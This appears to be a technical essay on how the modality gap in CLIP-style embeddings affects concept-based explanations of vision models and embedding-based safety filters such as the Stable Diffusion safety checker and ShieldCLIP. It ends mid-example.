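A reviewer may want to know what a vision model has picked up from an image, described in words. The usual method embeds a vocabulary with the text encoder, finds the words that best match an image embedding or a direction inside the model, and uses them as the explanation. The modality gap can distort which words match best. Centring the embeddings corrects much of this distortion, but many explanations are wrong for other reasons, such as when the vocabulary lacks the right word or the description is unrelated to how the model reached its decision.

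### Why generic words can win

The simplest way to explain an image with words is to rank every word by its cosine similarity to the image. As in zero-shot classification, text bias then raises the rank of words that lie close to the average image, whatever the image being explained shows.

Suppose the word "lighthouse" has a content match of 0.12 with a photograph of a lighthouse and a text bias of 0.02, while the word "pics" has a content match of 0.08 and a text bias of 0.07. Without the constant, "pics" scores higher, at 0.15 to 0.14. Subtracting the mean image embedding from the photograph's embedding removes the text bias, so "lighthouse" then scores higher, at 0.12 to 0.08.

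Bhalla and colleagues applied SpLiCE, their method for rebuilding an image embedding from words, to the mean embedding of the MSCOCO photographs. With uncentred word embeddings, the mean decoded to "closeup", "flickr" (a photo-sharing website) and "posed". With centred ones, it decoded to "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". The gap causes only part of this bias toward certain words, because the mean image and text embeddings also share a large component.

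Bhalla and colleagues conclude that centring removes information about the modality but no content that distinguishes one image from another. The decoded words are consistent with the claim about modality, but it is harder to show from them that no distinguishing content is lost, because decoding can only reveal content that the vocabulary has a word for.

The result also depends on which collection the mean comes from. If every image in a log shows a computer desktop, the log's mean will contain "desktop", and centring with it will remove that word from every explanation. Centring with the mean of a more varied collection would keep the word.

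### How SpLiCE builds an image from words

Ranking words one at a time can miss a combination. If the vocabulary contains "red" and "apple" but not "red apple", each word alone gives half the description, but SpLiCE can combine them.

Bhalla and colleagues built the vocabulary from the most frequent words and two-word phrases in LAION-400M captions, after filtering out unsafe material. They dropped terms that had a similarity above 0.9 to another term, and phrases that had a similarity above 0.9 to the average of their two words. This left the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common phrases.

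SpLiCE allows only non-negative weights because most concepts, such as "tiger", have no opposite that a negative weight could represent, although some, such as "day", do. The text embeddings lie in a cone, and any sum of them with non-negative weights stays inside it. Such a sum cannot match the image embeddings, which lie outside the cone because of the modality gap.

In the earlier three-dimensional example, every image has a third coordinate of 0.6 and every text has one of −0.6. Any sum of texts with non-negative weights therefore has a negative third coordinate and cannot match an image. The highest cosine similarity such a sum can reach is 0.28, which the matching text achieves alone. Negative weights would give an exact but useless solution, in which the image equals −1 times the text for the opposite subject.

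After centring, each image in the example coincides with its matching text. SpLiCE therefore centres the embeddings before it fits the words:

1. Centre and rescale the image embedding, using the mean of the MSCOCO images. Call the result z.
2. Do the same to each word embedding, using the vocabulary's mean, and put the results in the columns of a matrix C.
3. Find the non-negative weights w that minimise the expression below.
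4. To get back an ordinary CLIP embedding, rescale Cw to length one, add the image mean and rescale again.

$$\|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\sum_i w_i$$

The first term measures how badly the words reproduce the image, and the second increases with the total weight given to the words. If the words were all at right angles, each word's weight would be its similarity to the image minus λ, or zero if that is negative. At λ = 0.25, a word with a similarity of 0.30 would get a weight of 0.05, and a word with a similarity of 0.20 would get none. In practice, values of λ from 0.2 to 0.3 produced descriptions of 5 to 20 terms.

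Bhalla and colleagues tested SpLiCE without centring. Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, the similarity between the rebuilt and original embeddings, and the match between the chosen words and those in human captions all got worse. This is good evidence that SpLiCE needs centring, but the gap obstructs SpLiCE in an unusually direct way, so the result doesn't show that a simple ranking of words would benefit as much.

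Allowing negative weights slightly improved the similarity to the original embedding, but the words matched the captions less well because those with negative weights often named things that were not in the image.

With 20 to 35 terms per image, the rebuilt embeddings kept most of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. Accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101, from 67% to 66% on a dataset of scenes, and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007. However, the rebuilt embeddings were not close to the originals, and their cosine similarity to them was often no higher than with a vocabulary of random vectors.

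Bhalla and colleagues attribute the missing part to non-semantic "noise". Some of it may be content that the vocabulary cannot express, so a reviewer should treat the list of words as a partial description.

### A word and its negation

Such explanations cannot reliably express absence. Bhalla and colleagues compared 71 words with their antonyms, and every vocabulary term with the same term preceded by "not".

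| Pair | Average similarity before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| A word and its antonym | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| A word and "not" plus the word | 0.87 | 0.61 |

The modality gap cannot cause the high similarity between antonyms, or between a word and its negation, because both members of each pair are texts. Centring removes the component that all the words share, and it separates antonyms well, so most of their similarity came from that component. It separates words from their negations much less. Even after centring, a word is more similar to its negation than a typical MSCOCO photograph is to its caption.

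For a monitor, "weapon" and "not weapon" are therefore nearly the same query. If "weapon" is missing from an image's description, a reviewer also can't conclude that the image contains no weapon, because the fit drops any word that matches too weakly.

### Later methods that use the same centring

SpLiCE explains one image at a time. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) explain parts of CLIP's image encoder without using any images to find them. They study attention heads, which move information between parts of an image. One matrix in each head determines what information the head passes on. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions, one the head reads from and one it writes to.

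Gentile and colleagues describe each direction with a few phrases. For the strongest direction in one head, the phrases were "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors" and "scarlet reds". Before choosing the phrases, they subtract the mean image embedding of CC12M from the direction and the vocabulary mean from each phrase.

This use of centring is less clearly justified than the original one, because a direction that a head adds to an image embedding may not contain the average image embedding. Subtracting the average could then distort the direction instead of correcting it.

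In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to image classifiers that have no text encoder. They learn a linear map from the classifier's embeddings to CLIP's and centre the image and concept embeddings. They then erase concepts from an image's embedding, map the result back, and check whether the classifier's prediction changes.

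This gives abductive and contrastive explanations. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are removed. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose removal changes the prediction. For some images that a model correctly classified as ships, the concept "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction, which suggests that the model may rely on the ship's surroundings.

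Canizales and colleagues compute the image mean from the datasets they study. One of these, EuroSAT, contains only satellite images, so centring may remove what distinguishes them from other images. Both papers follow SpLiCE in centring their embeddings, so their choice is not independent evidence that centring improves explanations.

### Comparing explanations with the effect of hiding a concept

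A better test compares an explanation with the effect of removing the concept from the image. Tokas and colleagues ran this test for Hide and Seek, their method of hiding a concept such as "smiling" to measure how much a classifier relies on it. The method uses the concept's text embedding to retrieve 50 images and to find the patches to hide in each one.

The reference values come from outlines of where each concept appears. People drew the outlines for the faces in CelebA, and a segmentation model produced them for the everyday scenes in COCO-Stuff. For each concept, Tokas and colleagues blacked out the outlined regions in 100 images and averaged the change in probability. They then calculated the rank correlation between these averages and Hide and Seek's values, over 52 concept-class pairs for CelebA and 2,060 for COCO-Stuff.

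The table shows the effect of subtracting the mean text embedding from each concept vector, without the optional step that makes the vectors orthogonal. "Perception" is another image-text encoder.

| Encoder | CelebA, uncentred | CelebA, centred | COCO-Stuff, uncentred | COCO-Stuff, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.525 | 0.526 | 0.274 | 0.300 |
| CLIP | 0.409 | 0.371 | 0.272 | 0.331 |
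| OpenCLIP-H | 0.186 | 0.349 | 0.156 | 0.197 |
| Perception | 0.544 | 0.573 | 0.192 | 0.245 |

Centring raised the correlation for all four encoders on COCO-Stuff, by 0.026 to 0.059. These gains are well above the variation from rewording the prompt. With SigLIP, three phrasings of the concept gave correlations between 0.306 and 0.311 on COCO-Stuff. On CelebA, the same phrasings gave correlations between 0.605 and 0.634, a spread of 0.029. Centring lowered CLIP's correlation on CelebA by 0.038, only slightly more than that spread, but raised OpenCLIP-H's by 0.163, which is far more.

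The results show that the text mean can interfere with the choice of images and patches, but not that the modality gap is responsible. The correction removes the whole text mean, including the part that images share, and Tokas and colleagues did not separately test the part due to the gap.

The reference values also resemble Hide and Seek's own procedure, which may raise all its correlations. This matters less for the comparison in the table, because both versions share this advantage.

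Overlap between concepts sometimes mattered more than the text mean. Without centring, making the concept vectors orthogonal raised the correlation from 0.525 to 0.613 for SigLIP on CelebA, but lowered it from 0.409 to 0.257 for CLIP. Orthogonalization also shrinks what the concept vectors share, including much of their mean, which may be why centring added little after it.

### Features found in only one modality

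Centring removes only a constant offset. A sparse autoencoder learns features that each have their own direction, and these can capture finer differences between images and texts. Dhimoïla and colleagues trained autoencoders on a million LAION embeddings, with 20 active features per embedding.

To find out whether a feature belongs to one modality, they measured its energy, the average square of its activation, separately for images and texts. The image share of a feature's energy is

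$$q_i=\frac{E_i^{\text{image}}}{E_i^{\text{image}}+E_i^{\text{text}}}$$

A feature counts as shared if q lies between 0.05 and 0.95, and as image-only or text-only otherwise.

An ordinary autoencoder can split one shared concept into an image feature and a text feature, which makes the modalities look more different than they are. Dhimoïla and colleagues therefore added a small reward for using the same features for an image and its caption. In synthetic data with known shared concepts, the reward raised the match between learned and true activations from 0.29 to 0.52. When the data had no concepts identical in both modalities, the reward made little difference (0.83 without it and 0.81 with it), so it did not seem to produce false shared concepts.

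In the real models, the image-only features included badly cropped pictures and logos, and the text-only features included news language and lists of names. The strongest of these features in each modality pointed in almost the same direction, and no two were active at once. Together they behaved like a constant offset, as in the simple account of the gap.

Removing all the single-modality features closes more of the gap than centring does, but makes retrieval less accurate. The table shows the share of MSCOCO items whose correct match ranked first among 256 candidates, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. All figures are for the autoencoder's reconstructions of the embeddings.

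| Model | MSCOCO, unchanged | Centred | Shared features only | ImageNet, unchanged | Centred | Shared features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.4% | 55.1% | 43.0% | 35.0% | 36.7% | 34.0% |
| CLIP, large | 56.6% | 58.5% | 53.6% | 47.2% | 48.4% | 47.7% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 67.8% | 66.7% | 63.3% | 50.4% | 52.2% | 52.4% |
| SigLIP | 63.6% | 65.0% | 58.1% | 46.6% | 49.0% | 48.1% |

Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that this does not harm performance. That is roughly true for classification, but the smaller CLIP model lost more than ten points on MSCOCO retrieval. Some features that seemed to belong to one modality must therefore have helped match images with captions.

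The autoencoder lowered accuracy more than either correction did. CLIP's original embeddings scored 71% on the MSCOCO test and 60% on ImageNet, and rebuilding them from 20 features reduced those scores by 18 and 25 points. An explanation based on these features therefore leaves out much of what the model uses.

Features that activate only on images also limit what words can explain. For example, if no text activates a feature for bad cropping, the word nearest to that feature may name something unrelated. Reviewers can avoid this problem by looking at the images that activate the feature most strongly.

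### Finding what a classifier's errors have in common

Words can also describe a group of images that a classifier gets wrong. The method that Zhang and colleagues developed, which feeds sentences to a classifier trained on images, is directly exposed to the gap. Comparing two groups of images avoids most of it. Let ā_wrong and ā_right be the average content parts of the misclassified and correctly classified images in a class. The difference between the groups' average scores for a word with embedding y = μ_y + b is

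$$(\bar a_{\text{wrong}}-\bar a_{\text{right}})\cdot b+(\bar a_{\text{wrong}}-\bar a_{\text{right}})\cdot\mu_y$$

The mean image embedding cancels, so generic words lose their advantage. The last term is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Bhalla and colleagues used SpLiCE to compare groups in Waterbirds, a dataset whose training images mostly show land birds on land and water birds on water. In the training images, "bamboo" had a weight of 0.0196 for land birds, the highest of any concept, and 0.0007 for water birds. In the test images, the two weights were almost equal. A classifier that had learned to use the background would therefore fail on water birds photographed on land.

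On the Waterbirds dataset, a linear classifier correctly labelled 98% of land birds on land but only 48% of water birds on land. After Bhalla and colleagues removed "bamboo", "hiking" and terms related to forests from the classifier's input, accuracy rose to 60% for the water birds and fell by one point for the land birds. The removed words described a real cause of the errors, but most of the errors remained. Waterbirds is also an easy test of whether a method can discover such causes, because researchers already knew that its backgrounds were misleading.

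In CIFAR-100, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the clothing terms for "man" included "uniform" and "tuxedo". Bhalla and colleagues checked and found that at least 70 of the 600 images in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

Canizales and colleagues test whether a concept affects a model's errors. They collect images on which the model makes the same mistake and find the sets of concepts whose removal corrects the prediction. They then count how often each set appears across the group. A set whose removal corrects many of the predictions is a better candidate for the cause than a word that is merely common among the images.

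### Missing words

Correcting for the modality gap cannot add words that the vocabulary lacks. Bhalla and colleagues found that one- and two-word phrases could not easily describe ImageNet species such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding the class names to the vocabulary improved accuracy considerably.

SpLiCE's vocabulary excludes unsafe terms, which matters more in safety work. Gentile and colleagues found directions in CLIP for nudity and violence, and an explanation drawn from that vocabulary would have to describe them with harmless words. They therefore used ConceptNet, a multilingual collection of more than 1.3 million concepts that includes unsafe ones. ConceptNet reproduced the directions more accurately than three smaller vocabularies, regardless of the number of phrases used.

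A larger vocabulary also contains more obscure terms. For example, one direction that responds to body parts decoded to "facial", "inregisters", "polydactylies", "feet touch cold floor" and "foot", of which "foot" had the lowest weight.

Canizales and colleagues propose testing whether a vocabulary is large enough by erasing every concept in it from an image's embedding and running the classifier again. If the prediction stays the same for many images, the classifier is using something that the vocabulary cannot express.

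### Overlapping concepts

Two concepts can have similar embeddings because they often occur together. Tokas and colleagues give "baldness" and "male" as an example. A method for detecting one will then also respond to the other, even if the modality gap is zero.

Overlap between concepts also makes it difficult to erase just one. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to each of two concepts. If the concepts are at right angles, removing one without changing the similarity to the other moves the embedding by 0.30. If the concepts have a similarity of 0.9, the embedding has to move by at least 0.69, which is a large change for a vector of length one. The prediction may change because the embedding no longer resembles that of a real image.

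Words can also reflect what CLIP associates with an image rather than what the image shows. In ImageNet's "kimono" class, "doll" was the seventh most common concept, although every photograph showed a real person. Such associations are useful for studying CLIP's biases but misleading as descriptions of the photographs.

### Explanations that do not match the model

A concept bottleneck explains a classifier by imitating it. The text-based version scores each image's similarity to each concept in a written list, then trains a linear model on those scores to reproduce the classifier's predictions. The linear model's weights serve as the explanation.

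The gap might seem to be a serious problem here, because every input is an image-text similarity. But the text bias and the constant do not vary between images, so the linear model's own constant term can absorb them. Tokas and colleagues also tested a version that learns its concepts from labelled images and involves no text. These are the correlations with the measured effects of hiding each concept from a ResNet-18 classifier:

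| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, concepts from labelled images | 0.180 | 0.058 |
| Bottleneck, concepts from CLIP | 0.149 | 0.168 |
| Bottleneck, concepts from SigLIP | 0.208 | 0.163 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.615 | 0.315 |

The version without text did no better overall, so the gap is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. A more likely reason is that a linear model can reproduce another model's predictions while relying on different concepts.

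Because the reference values favour Hide and Seek, Tokas and colleagues ran a second test. They added a coloured block to a growing share of the training images, with a different colour for each class. As classifiers came to depend on the block, their accuracy on images without it fell, so a faithful method should have given the real concepts lower scores. Hide and Seek's scores had correlations with that accuracy of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. The two text-based bottlenecks had correlations of 0.71 and 0.66 on CelebA but −0.62 and −0.63 on COCO-Stuff, where their scores tended to rise as accuracy fell.

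Translating between models can introduce errors too. Canizales and colleagues mapped embeddings from VGG19, an older image classifier, into CLIP's space and back without erasing anything. The measured strength of "horns" fell from 0.99 to 0.44, and that of "wings" rose from 0.00 to 0.33. Any explanation of VGG19 that passes through CLIP is subject to these errors.

People can't detect such failures by reading the words. In a user study by Bhalla and colleagues, participants saw 20 correctly classified images and preferred SpLiCE's explanations to those of two bottleneck methods, both for relevance to the image and for informativeness. Participants could judge whether the words fitted the picture, but not whether the model had used those concepts.

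Making an explanation easier to read can make it less accurate. Gentile and colleagues found that choosing the phrases nearest to a direction gave coherent descriptions that reproduced the direction poorly. Choosing phrases only for accuracy gave a closer match but mixed unrelated ideas. Their own method favors phrases that resemble those already chosen, so some of the coherence in its explanations comes from the selection rule and not from CLIP.

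## Safety filters that compare embeddings

A safety filter bases its decisions on similarity scores, so a distorted score can lead it to block a harmless image or let a harmful one through. The modality gap directly affects filters that compare images with words and filters that apply one threshold to both images and text, though a designer can cancel most of the resulting offset in scores by choosing the thresholds well. Filters that compare images with other images, or that classify image embeddings alone, don't have this offset.

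### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The best-known filter that compares images with words is the safety checker for Stable Diffusion. Bumblebee, an open-source library of pretrained models, includes a public version of its code. The checker stores 17 unsafe concepts and 3 "sensitive" ones, all embedded in advance with CLIP's text encoder. Each concept has its own hand-set threshold. If x is the embedding of a new image, c_j the embedding of unsafe concept j and t_j its threshold, the checker calculates

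$$s_j=x\cdot c_j-t_j+\delta$$

The filter blocks the image if s_j is above zero for any of the 17 unsafe concepts. The adjustment δ is normally zero. It rises to 0.01 if the image exceeds the threshold for any sensitive concept, which makes the filter slightly stricter on all 17 unsafe concepts.

The original code from Hugging Face also has a general adjustment, set to zero by default. According to a comment in the code, raising it makes the filter stronger but also more likely to block harmless images.

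The model card for Stable Diffusion v1-4, as reproduced by the hosting company DeepInfra, says the checker compares "class probability", but the code uses cosine similarities. This matters for the modality gap because anything that raised all of an image's scores equally would cancel if the checker converted them into probabilities across the concepts, but it doesn't cancel when the checker compares cosine similarities with fixed thresholds.

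### What separate thresholds correct

Over many images, the average score for concept j is μ_x · c_j, where μ_x is the mean image embedding. This average contains both the constant offset between images and texts and the concept's own text bias. Subtracting it from the score and from the threshold leaves the decision unchanged:

$$x\cdot c_j-t_j=(x-\mu_x)\cdot c_j-(t_j-\mu_x\cdot c_j)$$

The last bracketed term is the margin by which an image's score must exceed the average before the filter blocks it. Setting this margin separately for each concept corrects for the offset without changing any embeddings.

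Suppose the average image scores 0.14 for one concept and 0.20 for another, and a margin of 0.08 suits both. The thresholds should then be 0.22 and 0.28. With a common threshold of 0.25, the margins would be 0.11 and 0.05, so the filter would miss more images of the first concept and raise more false alarms for the second.

The image bias remains, and it is the same for every concept, so an image unusually close to the average text is closer to all 17 thresholds. Based on the earlier figures for a smaller CLIP model, the part of this bias caused by the gap typically varies by about 0.018 between images. If the checker's larger model is similar, this variation is greater than the 0.01 by which the checker tightens its thresholds.

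A designer might also want to screen users' prompts with the same list of concepts. Prompts and concepts are both text, and CLIP similarity scores are much higher between two texts than between an image and a text, so a threshold that suits images would block most harmless prompts. Each concept therefore needs separate thresholds for images and prompts.

### When to refit the thresholds

A threshold is only valid for the average score it was based on, and three kinds of change can move that average.

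- **A new encoder.** The concepts need new embeddings, and the new scores may have a different average and spread. The checker's thresholds belong to CLIP ViT-L/14, the larger model on which it is built, and would mean little with SigLIP.
- **A new source of images.** If the mean image embedding changes from μ_x to μ_x′, the average score for concept j changes by (μ_x′ − μ_x) · c_j. This amount differs between concepts. A rise of 0.03 would reduce a margin of 0.08 to 0.05.
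- **A gap correction.** Shifting or centring the embeddings changes every concept's average, and a shift also favours some concepts over others.

A change in the source of the images can affect a filter's scores even without a modality gap. Beach photographs, for example, may score higher for a concept related to nudity because they show more bare skin. Refitting the threshold can restore the intended false-alarm rate, but the filter may then miss more harmful images if their scores are now closer to those of harmless ones.

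People reuse the checker without refitting it. In the forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, users discuss attaching it to fine-tuned models, and one says he doesn't believe it was trained for a particular version of Stable Diffusion. He may be right, but someone still chose the thresholds by hand. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* leaves the training data and testing data sections blank, so an operator cannot tell from it which images the thresholds suit.

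Refitting requires labelled images from the new source, and the operator has to check the concepts together as well as one at a time. If each of 17 concepts wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless images, the whole filter can block up to 1.7% of them. The total is lower if the concepts tend to wrongly block the same images.

### Errors without a known link to the gap

The checker makes visible mistakes, such as blocking a generated picture of dolphins (Boykis, 2022). Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, considered it suitable for warning users but avoided using it to measure unsafe output because of its "high false positive rate". Image bias could cause such false alarms, but so could low thresholds or a real visual resemblance to a forbidden concept.

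Differences between datasets don't identify the cause either. In Li and colleagues' T2ISafety comparison, the checker's F1 score was 0.358 on the generated images of UnsafeDiff and 0.263 on SMID, a set of photographs rated for their moral content. MultiHeaded uses no text, so the gap cannot affect it, yet its scores varied much more: 0.942 on UnsafeDiff, its own dataset, and 0.175 on SMID. F1 also doesn't show whether a filter's errors are misses or false alarms, and a badly placed threshold usually increases one while reducing the other.

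There appears to be no published experiment that varies the modality gap and counts an unsafe-image filter's misses and false alarms. Such an experiment would have to refit the filter's thresholds at each gap size, because otherwise it would mostly measure the effect of outdated thresholds.

### Offensive labels and hateful memes

The closest evidence comes from two tests by Liang and colleagues in 2022, neither of which seems to have been replicated on newer models. In one, CLIP chose among 21 descriptions for each of 10,954 face photographs from FairFace, a dataset labelled by race, gender and age. Fourteen descriptions combined a race with a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

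Liang and colleagues shifted the embeddings along a gap vector calculated on MSCOCO. The table shows how often CLIP chose a non-human or crime-related label at each distance between the means. The last row gives CLIP's overall accuracy.

| FairFace group | Gap 0.07 | Gap 0.82 (original) | Gap 0.97 | Gap 1.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 42.4% |
| White | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.7% | 47.8% |
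| Indian | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| Latino | 11.9% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 11.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 16.9% | 6.3% | 5.2% | 21.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 3.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| East Asian | 5.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy | 56.0% | 58.2% | 57.4% | 40.8% |

Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced offensive labels for every group, but some reductions were tiny. The groups average about 1,565 photographs, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points is only one or two faces. Non-human labels for White faces rose from 0.2% to 0.4%, although the total for that group fell. Accuracy fell by 0.0078, about ten times the drop of 0.0008 that Liang and colleagues mention in their text.

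Larger changes to the gap in either direction did much more harm. With the gap nearly closed, almost all the offensive labels were crime-related, and their share for Latino faces rose from 2.8% to 11.8%. With the gap at 1.29, CLIP gave non-human labels to 40.5% of Black faces and 42.4% of White faces, up from 0.1% and 0.2%.

This pattern fits the class bias that a shift introduces, which reverses when the shift widens the gap instead of closing it. Closing the gap seems to favour the crime-related labels, while widening it seems to favour the non-human labels. If so, the modest improvement at 0.97 would come from a favourable balance between the two biases rather than from better recognition of faces.

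The classifier scores these labels against one another, whereas a filter like the Stable Diffusion checker tests each concept separately. The FairFace test therefore shows that moving embeddings can change which people a classifier's errors harm, but it cannot be used to predict how many unsafe images a filter with refitted thresholds would miss.

The other test used Hateful Memes, a set of images with overlaid text, and the prompts "a meme" and "a hatespeech meme". The best shift left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.58, not far above chance. The small change is expected if the hatefulness score is the difference between an image's similarities to the two prompts. Before rescaling, a shift changes that difference by the same amount for every image, so the ranking stays the same and so does the AUC. A filter with a fixed cut-off could still classify many images differently after the shift.

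The low AUC itself has other likely causes. A meme can be hateful because of how its words and picture combine, and CLIP has to detect that from a single image embedding.

### Comparing images with example images

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that uses no text. They stored 500 neutral, 500 pornographic and 500 suggestive images. The filter gave each new image the class of the stored image with the most similar embedding. The suggestive class served as a buffer for uncertain cases.

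With an ordinary CLIP model, the filter put 89.4% of the safe test images in the neutral class, 6.6% in the buffer and 4.0% in the pornographic class. For the unsafe test images, the figures were 0.2%, 8.2% and 91.6%. An operator could have human reviewers check the buffer, which held most of the images that the filter failed to classify correctly.

Croce and colleagues also removed the buffer and compared the filter with the LAION NSFW ("not safe for work") detector, a small classifier trained on CLIP image embeddings from 240,000 examples. LAION's maintainers used this detector to remove 176 million images from their web collection.

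| Filter | Safe images classified correctly | Unsafe images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest example image, CLIP | 95.4% | 99.4% |
| LAION NSFW detector | 98.2% | 99.6% |

The example filter missed only 0.6% of unsafe images, and it used less than 1% as many labelled images as the detector was trained on. Its false alarms are a bigger problem when unsafe images are rare. In a collection of 100,000 images of which 1% are unsafe, it would correctly flag about 994 images and wrongly flag about 4,550, compared with about 1,780 wrongly flagged by the trained detector.

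These results show that CLIP's image embeddings can separate explicit from neutral pictures very well, but they do not show that the modality gap makes word-based filters perform worse. Croce and colleagues did not run the Stable Diffusion checker on the same images, and their stored examples and test images came from the same dataset. Pornography is also easier to define by example than categories such as fraud or harassment.

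Avoiding the modality gap does not guarantee a good filter. DINO, which has only an image encoder and therefore no modality gap, correctly classified 79.0% of the safe images and 86.8% of the unsafe ones in the version with a buffer. CLIP did better on both.

### Moving unsafe embeddings toward safe ones

Storing examples requires a collection of unsafe images, which can be hard to assemble for ethical and practical reasons. Researchers have therefore used generated images and captions to change the encoder itself so that systems built on it produce less harmful output.

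*Safe-CLIP* (2023) describes one such method, in which a language model rewrites safe captions as unsafe ones and an image generator turns these into pictures. Training then weakens CLIP's links between unsafe inputs and the unsafe regions of the embedding space. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) argue that forcing each unsafe concept toward one fixed safe target damages what the model has learned. They instead move each concept toward the most similar safe alternative, which recovered up to 8.0% of zero-shot accuracy compared with earlier methods.

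Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, address a different fault in earlier training, which treated every generated pair as unsafe even though a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office. They generated 195,000 pairs from real photographs and captions and labelled the image and text of each pair separately. Only 52.3% of the pairs were unsafe in both modalities. Only the text was unsafe in 30.5%, only the image in 8.4%, and neither in 8.8%.

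ShieldCLIP moves only the unsafe parts. Write V and T for the image and text encoders during training, and V₀ and T₀ for frozen copies of the originals. For an unsafe image v̄ and caption t̄, made from the safe image v and caption t, the redirection loss is

$$L_{\text{redirect}}=-\cos\big(V(\bar v),V_0(v)\big)-\cos\big(T(\bar t),T_0(t)\big)$$

Training moves the embedding of an unsafe image toward the original embedding of a safe image, and the embedding of an unsafe caption toward that of a safe caption. Other loss terms keep the embeddings of safe inputs in place and preserve the matches between images and text. Each redirection target has the same modality as the input, so the redirection loss does not push the model to close the modality gap.

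Poppi and colleagues tested the encoders by searching a mixture of safe and unsafe items with unsafe queries. The table gives the share of searches whose top result was harmful. ViSUv2 is their own generated dataset, and NudeNet supplies real sexual images. The last column is the unweighted average of the six accuracies they report.

| Encoder | ViSUv2, text query for images | ViSUv2, image query for text | NudeNet, text query for images | NudeNet, image query for text | Zero-shot accuracy, six datasets |
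|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.2% | 95.4% | 57.1% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| Safe-CLIP | 62.9% | 71.2% | 8.2% | 28.8% | 73.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 21.0% | 23.1% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 77.1% |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.6% |

A filter that works for text queries can still fail for image queries. On the NudeNet images, SafeR-CLIP returned no harmful images for text queries but returned harmful text for image queries more often than the original CLIP did. When Poppi and colleagues trained ShieldCLIP with only the cosine terms, harmful results fell to 0.0% for text queries and rose to 100.0% for image queries. A constant offset between image and text embeddings cannot explain this asymmetry, because each search compares candidates from only one modality. Moving unsafe images and unsafe texts separately can disrupt the matches between them, which the other loss terms are meant to protect.

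Some of ShieldCLIP's advantage on ViSUv2 comes from its training data. After training on the same dataset, Safe-CLIP returned harmful results for 34.9% of text queries and 15.2% of image queries, which was better than ShieldCLIP on image queries. But on the older ViSU dataset, this version of Safe-CLIP returned harmful text for 59.9% of image queries, compared with 22.6% for ShieldCLIP.

The benefits carry over to systems that use only one of the encoders. Using ShieldCLIP's text encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.4 cut the share of harmful images generated from a set of risky prompts from 38.1% to 3.5%. Safe-CLIP's cut it to 21.8%. The classifiers behind these figures had also labelled ShieldCLIP's training images, but the fall was similar, from 24.8% to 1.8%, when measured with LlavaGuard, a moderation model not used in the labelling. Poppi and colleagues also put the image encoders into LLaVA,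 a generative vision-language model, and gave it NudeNet images. The share of harmful captions fell from 58.6% to 14.6% with Safe-CLIP and 12.5% with ShieldCLIP.

### The cost to ordinary use and to monitoring

Redirection also affects harmless inputs. ShieldCLIP lost little accuracy on average, but its accuracy on photographs of food fell from 88.1% to 79.5%, and Safe-CLIP's fell to 74.8%. Image generation also got worse. FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, rose from 14.7 to 17.8 with ShieldCLIP's text encoder.

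It is less clear how much the method harms ordinary image-text retrieval. Poppi and colleagues used recall to decide when to stop training, which should limit the damage, but in their main results they measured usefulness through classification and image generation. Giving more weight to redirection reduced harmful results for image queries from 20.8% to 8.2%, but raised FID to 19.6 and made generated images match their prompts less closely. An operator who also needs the encoder for ordinary search should measure recall on harmless queries before replacing CLIP.

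ShieldCLIP aims to redirect an unsafe input by giving it the embedding that the original model would give to a cleaned-up version. If this succeeds, a similarity filter built on ShieldCLIP's encoder would lose much of the difference it is supposed to detect. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA described a sink full of red liquid that appeared to be blood when it used the original encoder, but a sink filled with water when it used ShieldCLIP's. A system can use a redirected encoder to generate safer content, but the filter that checks the content should keep the original encoder.

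## Applying text-trained safety classifiers to images

Harmful text is easier to collect than harmful images, so a developer may want to train a safety classifier on text and use it on both text and images. With contrastive embeddings, the modality gap adds a roughly constant amount to every image's score, and training often keeps that amount small. Text-trained classifiers still lose accuracy on images, mostly for reasons other than the gap. In generative vision-language models, adding an image can weaken refusals, but the evidence that a separation between images and text causes this is weaker than several papers suggest.

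### How the gap changes a linear classifier's score

Suppose a linear classifier with weights w and constant b flags a text embedding y if its score, w · y + b, is positive. If the matching image embedding x equals y + g, its score is

$$w\cdot x+b=(w\cdot y+b)+w\cdot g$$

Suppose a linear safety classifier with weight vector w is trained on text embeddings, and each image's embedding equals that of its matching text plus a constant gap vector g. The image and the text get the same score if w is orthogonal to g. Otherwise, the gap shifts every image's score by the same amount, w·g, which changes how many images the classifier flags at a fixed threshold but not their ranking.

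In the earlier three-dimensional example, texts have a third coordinate of −0.6 and images have one of 0.6. Suppose a classifier should flag the half of all subjects whose first coordinate is positive. These three classifiers all do this perfectly on text:

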